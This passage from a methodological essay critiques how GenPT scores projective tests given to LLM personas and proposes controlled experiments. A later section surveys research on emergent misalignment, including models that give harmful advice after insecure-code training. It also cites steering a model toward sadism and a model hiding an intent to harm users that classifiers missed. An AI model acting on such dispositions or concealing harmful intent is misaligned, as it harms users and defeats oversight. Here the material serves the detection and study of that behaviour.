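The model also interpreted the transcripts more favorably than the researchers did. It described Gemini's emotions as well controlled despite the five answers based on color alone. It attributed the tested models' repeated questions to the examiner to healthy curiosity, whereas Csigó and Cserey thought such questions might indicate dependence in a human subject. They suggest that the model's interpretation was biased, but they coded the answers by consensus without measuring their agreement, and there is no label for Gemini's emotional control to check either interpretation against.

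### GenPT's scoring instructions

GenPT uses much smaller models for both tasks, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, so Dzega and colleagues' results can't be used to support its scores. The instructions in the preprint add further difficulties.

For each story, Wang and colleagues tell the interpreter that it is a senior clinical psychologist certified in SCORS-G. They give it one abbreviated set of descriptions for all eight scales, in which 4 means "adequate but limited" and 6 or 7 means "rich, nuanced, well-integrated". These descriptions suit the complexity of characters better than the handling of aggression. If two people in a story calmly settle a quarrel, for example, it is hard to say what a rich and nuanced handling of aggression would be.

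The interpreter also scores each story without seeing the picture, whereas Dzega and colleagues gave their scorer the picture. This matters because some pictures prompt darker stories. In Dzega and colleagues' study, the two lowest averages came from the silhouette at the window (5.47) and a huddled figure with a gun nearby (5.67), and people also tell more negative stories about these cards. Without the picture, a scorer can't tell whether the gun was on the card or the examinee added it, so it can't take that into account.

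Two of the scoring rules conflict. The interpreter must give a 4 when a story offers no evidence for a scale, but it must not give consecutive identical scores "unless the evidence is truly identical". If a short story about a lighthouse contains nothing relevant to the last three scales on the list (aggression, self-esteem and identity), the first rule requires 4, 4, 4. The second may push the interpreter towards 4, 5, 4 or 4, 3, 4 if it doesn't treat three absences of evidence as identical.

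The second rule is presumably there because a scorer may form one general impression of a story and give it the same number on every scale. But telling the interpreter to vary the numbers doesn't give it evidence for the differences. If it raised the self-esteem score by a point in all eight stories just to break up a run of 4s, the persona's average for self-esteem would rise by a full point with no basis in the stories.

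The inkblot instructions pose a worse problem because they require the interpreter to count only features that are clearly present in the text. Fit and popularity are never clear without the blots or any norms for them. A scorer that followed the rule strictly would enter zero for popular answers and for all three grades of fit. The cognitive score would then reduce to −WSumCog, the penalty for confused thinking, and every persona that gave coherent answers would get the same score.

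The scoring models probably guess which answers count as popular. Each answer comes with a card number from 1 to 10, so a scorer might apply the norms for the original cards and count a bat as popular on any card where people usually see one. That could work for a new blot that closely resembles the original, but it would bring back the familiar answers that the new blots were meant to avoid.

The interpreter returns all 22 counts at once, with one or two short paragraphs of explanation. It doesn't have to list the codes for each answer. If a reader counted four human figures in the answers and the interpreter reported six, the reader could not tell where the extra two came from.

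Human ratings could show how much these problems matter, and Wang and colleagues describe collecting such ratings. Five graduate students in fine arts first annotated the stories and inkblot answers for narrative elements, visual metaphors and emotional expression. A licensed counselor and three graduate students in psychology then scored these responses with SCORS-G and criteria based on the Rorschach, and also rated the sentence completions. The annotators discussed their disagreements. The preprint calls the resulting labels the "gold standard" for evaluating GenPT, but it gives no figure for how well the models agreed with those labels or how well the annotators agreed with one another.

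### When better writing looks like better health

Even an accurate scorer can give a misleading result if the scale also measures something else. On SCORS-G's scales for complexity and social causality, which correlate with intelligence in people, stories score higher when characters have mixed feelings and their actions are connected to what they want. A miserable person who writes well can therefore score higher than a contented person whose stories lack these features.

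In GenPT, the same unnamed model presumably plays every client, so its general ability can shift all the readings together but can't explain why one client gets a worse reading than another. GPT-5's stories scored well above Llama 3.2's when neither model had a persona. If a diagnostician treated low scores as signs of depression, the same client might seem healthier when GPT-5 played the part than when Llama did.

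Clients' scores can differ because of how they speak, since their profiles specify "vocabulary level" and communication style. Suppose the retired teacher is severely depressed but eloquent, while the clerk is well but speaks in short, plain sentences. The teacher's stories score 6 for complexity, social causality and identity, and 3 on the other five scales. The clerk's stories score 4 on everything. The teacher's average is (3 × 6 + 5 × 3) / 8, or about 4.1, slightly healthier than the clerk's 4.0.

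GenPT gives the diagnostician the eight scales separately, so a good diagnostician could notice the teacher's low scores for emotional tone and self-esteem. The published design does not ensure this, because it includes no formula for weighing one scale against another. Discarding the complexity scale would also be a mistake, since a depressed person may also tell a simpler story.

The inkblot scores have a similar problem. Wood and colleagues group human movement answers with the measures of mental ability. They do the same with EA, the total of movement and color answers, which GenPT uses in its stress-coping formula. GenPT's interpersonal score multiplies the number of human movement answers by three. In Csigó and Cserey's sessions, GPT-4o gave seven human movement answers and Gemini gave one, so this term alone would put GPT-4o 18 points ahead on interpersonal relations.

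The number of answers also affects the scores. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that more intelligent people tend to give more answers to the Rorschach. In a study of psychiatric patients, those who gave more answers also scored higher on several indexes of pathology, with correlations from .25 to .60. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something violent as someone who gives 14. Models also show a twofold difference, from Grok's 10 answers to Gemini's 20 on the same ten cards.

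GenPT's formulas use raw counts and don't adjust for the number of answers. If an examinee gave two answers to each blot instead of one, with the same mix of good and bad, a cognitive score of 6 would become 12. An interpersonal score of −5 would become −10, so a talkative persona would look more disturbed than a quiet one that saw the same proportion of hostile figures.

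## Which experiments would separate a real signal from leakage and noise?

GenPT's accuracy figures can't show whether the stories reflected the clients' depression or a scorer favored a common level and was right by chance. Several runs that each change one thing could separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues have already built the condition that withholds the label, and the other conditions could mostly reuse their materials.

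### Six arms and a repeat

Every arm should use the same examinee model, scorer, pictures, inkblots and sentence openings. Otherwise a bleaker picture could pass for a bleaker persona.

In the label-stated arm, researchers add one sentence to the prompt, such as "Your depression risk is 2 on a scale from 0 to 3." This arm mainly tests whether the pictures and the scorer work. If the scorer can't recover the level even when the prompt states it, the problem probably lies in the pictures or the scorer, and a failure with the label withheld would be weak evidence about the profiles. High accuracy in this arm wouldn't show that the profiles carry a signal, because the prompt supplies the answer. Accuracy could also be low because models tend to exaggerate a named severity.

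An anime character's name can help both the examinee and the scorer, so the arm that hides names needs two steps. Researchers would first mask the names in the existing responses and score them again to measure how much the scorer relies on names. They would then put invented names in the prompt and collect new responses. Peng and Chen tried only something like the second step.

The no-persona arm has a precedent in the picture stories that Dzega and colleagues collected. This arm has no labels to match, but it shows which level the scorer assigns to the model's default stories. If that level is 2 and most clients also get a 2, the profiles have little effect.

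Shuffling requires no new stories. Researchers keep the readings, reassign the labels among the personas at random, and repeat this thousands of times. The average accuracy is

Σₖ (share of labels at level k) × (share of readings at level k).

Suppose six of the 15 clients are at level 2 and the scorer gives everyone a 2. Its accuracy is 40% with the true labels and 40% in every shuffle, so it has learned nothing from the stories. The shuffled accuracy is a fairer baseline than 25%.

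In the last arm, the scorer reads the profile instead of a story, to estimate how much the profile reveals. If the scorer is 60% accurate with profiles and 40% accurate with stories, against a baseline of 25%, the stories preserve (40 − 25) / (60 − 25), or about 43%, of the accuracy above the baseline. A better reader might find hints in the profile that this scorer missed, so the 60% is a minimum. If the scorer does better with stories than with profiles, researchers should look for a leak, such as a risk score elsewhere in the examinee's prompt.

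The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounted for everything. "Baseline" is the accuracy with shuffled labels, and "copying" means the responses repeat a label from the prompt.

| Arm | Real signal | Copying | Recognition of the character | Scorer bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label withheld | Above baseline | At baseline | Above baseline | At baseline | At baseline |
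| Label stated | Similar or higher | Far above baseline | Little change | No change | No change |
| Name hidden | Little change | No change | Falls to baseline | No change | No change |
| No persona | Readings vary less than with personas | Readings much as with personas | Readings vary less than with personas | Same favorite level as with personas | As scattered as with personas |
| Labels shuffled | Accuracy drops | Drops only if the label was stated | Accuracy drops | No drop | No drop |
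| Scorer reads the profile | At least as accurate as with stories | Depends on hints in the profile | High with the name, low without it | At baseline | Above baseline if only the stories are noisy |
| Neutral repeat | κ well above 0 | κ near 0 | κ well above 0 | Many identical readings, but κ near 0 | κ near 0 |

Real results would probably mix several columns. The arms also can't fully separate a real signal from a paraphrase of the profile. Given a picture of a figure at a window, the clerk might tell a story about a divorced clerk who can't sleep, and the scorer would then be reading details copied from the profile. A researcher could check for this by deleting every passage that restates the profile and scoring the rest. If the scores stayed accurate, the persona would have affected parts of the stories that its description doesn't supply.

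The neutral repeat measures reliability, and it is more useful when done in three stages. Scoring the same responses twice shows how much the scorer varies. Collecting new responses to the same items adds the variation in the examinee's storytelling, and changing the items adds the effect of the particular pictures and sentence openings. GenPT's low agreement between framings could come from any of these three sources of variation.

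### How many personas would it take?

Suppose a test's true accuracy is 40% and guessing would give 25%. A study has 80% power if it would detect that difference in 80% of attempts. At the usual 5% significance level, the necessary number of personas is

n = [1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60)]² / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 71.

With 15 personas, a result needs at least 8 correct readings to be significant. A test with a true accuracy of 40% would get that many only about 21% of the time, so GenPT's experiment would probably have missed a real signal of this size.

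A random sample of 71 counseling clients would still be too small, because always answering 0 would be right for about 32% of them, and telling 40% accuracy from 32% takes about 275. Researchers can avoid needing the larger sample by choosing equal numbers of clients from each level. With 18 at each of the four levels, or 72 in all, giving the same answer every time would be right for only 25%.

Comparing two arms takes more personas than comparing one arm with guessing. Suppose the scorer labels 55% of personas correctly from profiles and 40% from stories, with 25% labeled correctly only from the profile and 10% only from the stories. Detecting that difference takes about 120 personas, or 30 at each level. The more than 1,000 counseling profiles could probably supply them. The name-hidden arm would need many more fictional characters than the present 15, because testing each of those eight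 times would yield 120 readings but still only 15 labels.

A larger sample would also make the repeat more informative. If two neutral sessions correlated at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.29 to 0.89 with 15 personas and from 0.56 to 0.80 with 71.

### Putting the state into the model

In all these arms, the persona comes from text, which a model can paraphrase. A stronger test would change the model instead, by training one copy towards a disposition and another on matched harmless material, then giving both the same prompt. Each copy's training would be its label.

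Such training can affect answers far from the training material. Betley and colleagues first reported the best-known case in 2025. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned in the medical, finance and sports domains gave misaligned responses to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of 168 prompts from other domains. If picture stories behaved similarly, two or three of GenPT's eight stories would show the disposition, and averaging all eight would hide much of it.

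Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls barely changed. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 10% to 55% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Because the training had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, a projective test that found nothing in that model would hardly have failed.

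Training can also damage a model's writing. Domingues and colleagues found that the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points on average. SCORS-G scores depend partly on storytelling quality, so a model could look disturbed only because its writing is incoherent. A projective experiment would need the same checks on coherence and general ability.

The comparison should also include questionnaires, because models can sometimes describe how training changed them. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models that Betley and colleagues had trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to a model's weights, is enough to produce this ability. However, *Introspection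 Adapters* (2026) notes that the ability is unreliable without further training.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) compared such self-descriptions with behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness correlated at 0.79. But retraining lowered the trivia models' self-ratings from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The absolute levels aren't directly comparable, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Still, these models would be good for testing whether indirect tests can detect something that direct questions miss.

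### Changing activations instead of weights

Researchers can also alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one such method, the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025). They subtract the model's average activations without a trait from its average activations with the trait to get a vector v. During generation, they replace an activation h with h + αv. A larger α strengthens the trait, and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers could therefore use four values of α in place of GenPT's four levels, without mentioning the trait in the prompt.

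Blas, Jia and Ferrara tested vectors of this kind for the Big Five in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026). In open-ended answers, the vectors beat an established personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%, and their effect grew roughly in proportion to α. One example is close to a projective response. When the researchers injected a vector for sadism while Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short essay about *Finding Nemo*, the model described the father fish as relishing the suffering of others.

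The scoring is a weakness, though. To avoid paying for a large judge model, Blas and colleagues trained classifiers on the same statements they had used to derive the vectors, so a high score may partly reflect shared vocabulary. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), additional context easily overrode a vector's effect, so a projective test's own instructions might also mask an injected trait.

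In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) steered 12 models towards depressive symptoms such as guilt and low self-esteem while the models answered the same 30 questions over 50 rounds. Steering one symptom raised others, and many stayed high after the steering stopped at round 25. But for each answer, the model could see its previous answers to the other 29 questions, so depressive text in the prompt could have influenced the new answer. A projective test of a steered model would therefore need a new conversation for each item, such as an inkblot.

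### Has anyone given such models a projective test?

Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan made an early attempt using inkblots and an image-captioning network called Norman (Kessler, 2018, *MIT Scientists Create 'Psychopath' AI Named Norman*). They trained Norman on captions from an online forum about death and compared its descriptions of Rorschach inkblots with those of a standard network (MIT Media Lab, *Norman*). Norman's descriptions were gruesome, which shows that training data can determine what a network reports in an inkblot. But a network trained on captions about death may describe any picture in similar terms.

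*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) is the closest test of language models. Milano and Marocco trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with two healthy and two unhealthy reactions, rather than writing a depressed persona into the test prompt. In the depression version, the correct output was always the number of a withdrawn or self-blaming reaction. The training outputs were only digits, although the training prompts did instruct the models to pick the unhealthy option.

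The researchers then gave the models openings from Rotter's sentence completion test and examined the probabilities of the next word. After "I feel", a model trained on healthy choices gave "grateful" a probability of 0.40. For a model trained on depressive choices, the top words were "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04). One of these three words would appear in only about one completion in six, so a scorer would usually miss the signal in a single completion. If other openings behaved similarly, a session with 20 openings would contain three or four such completions.

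Milano and Marocco also trained two controls, one to choose at random and one to choose negative reactions unrelated to any disorder. The table gives their results for Qwen. The first two columns show the probability of choosing pathological answers on a questionnaire. The last shows how much the next-word probabilities changed, with 0 meaning no change.

| Training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire | Shift in sentence completions |
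|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Depressive choices | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

The questionnaires distinguish depression from paranoia very well, but the sentence completions don't, at least by this measure. Their intervals for depressive, paranoid and negative training overlap heavily, and random training produced about two thirds of the shift that depressive training did. The measure records how much the probabilities changed but not in which direction, so it could hardly have identified a disorder. Milano and Marocco define the measure as the distance from the healthy model, yet the healthy model itself scores 0.06, so the reference point is unclear.

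Nobody seems to have asked a scorer who doesn't know how a model was trained to identify its trained state from full stories or inkblot answers. Milano and Marocco's conditions would suit such an experiment. Training 18 models in each of the healthy, depressive, paranoid and negative conditions would give 72 models, about the number the power calculation requires when the chance of guessing right is 25%. Each model would need its own training run, because repeated sessions with one model might only show that the scorer recognizes that model. The runs are short, at about 375 steps each.

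Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, have released models that would suit this test. They trained 11 personas into each of three small models. One persona is timid, over-apologetic and always in need of reassurance, so its stories should score low for self-esteem. The training data included the models' descriptions of their own characters, which makes this a weaker test than training on digits, but the prompt can still omit any such description.

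Stories could carry information about a trained-in state that a SCORS-G rater never notices, so a negative result would need careful interpretation. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026), a model with a secret wish to harm the user wrote answers from which Amram had filtered all noticeable misalignment. Models asked to classify the answers did poorly. Amram did much better by measuring how probable the text was under a base model, one without assistant training, after a header describing the persona. Scoring the stories with both SCORS-G and base-model probabilities would show whether the information was absent or merely missed by the SCORS-G ratings.

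### Is a trained-in disposition a psychological state?

A clinician could object that none of these models is depressed. A diagnosis of depression depends on a person's distress and how long it has lasted, and fine-tuning a model to choose withdrawal establishes neither. Lee and colleagues say their results should not be read as evidence that models suffer or have clinical disorders. Milano and Marocco note that no clinician validated their training scenarios, which another language model wrote.

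The objection is a good reason to avoid diagnostic language, but researchers can still measure how well the test works. Sensitivity is how often the test flags models that have the disposition, and specificity is how often it leaves other models unflagged. Calculating them requires knowing how each model was trained, but not whether "depression" is the right word for what the test found. If a test flagged 14 of the 18 models with depressive training and 3 of the other 54, its sensitivity would be 78% and its specificity 94%. A test that also flagged most of the models with negative training would be detecting general gloom.

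These figures would apply only to models altered in this way. A test that detects a trained-in disposition could still miss a persona given in the prompt, because the disposition affects everything the model writes, while the model's existing tendencies can weaken the persona.
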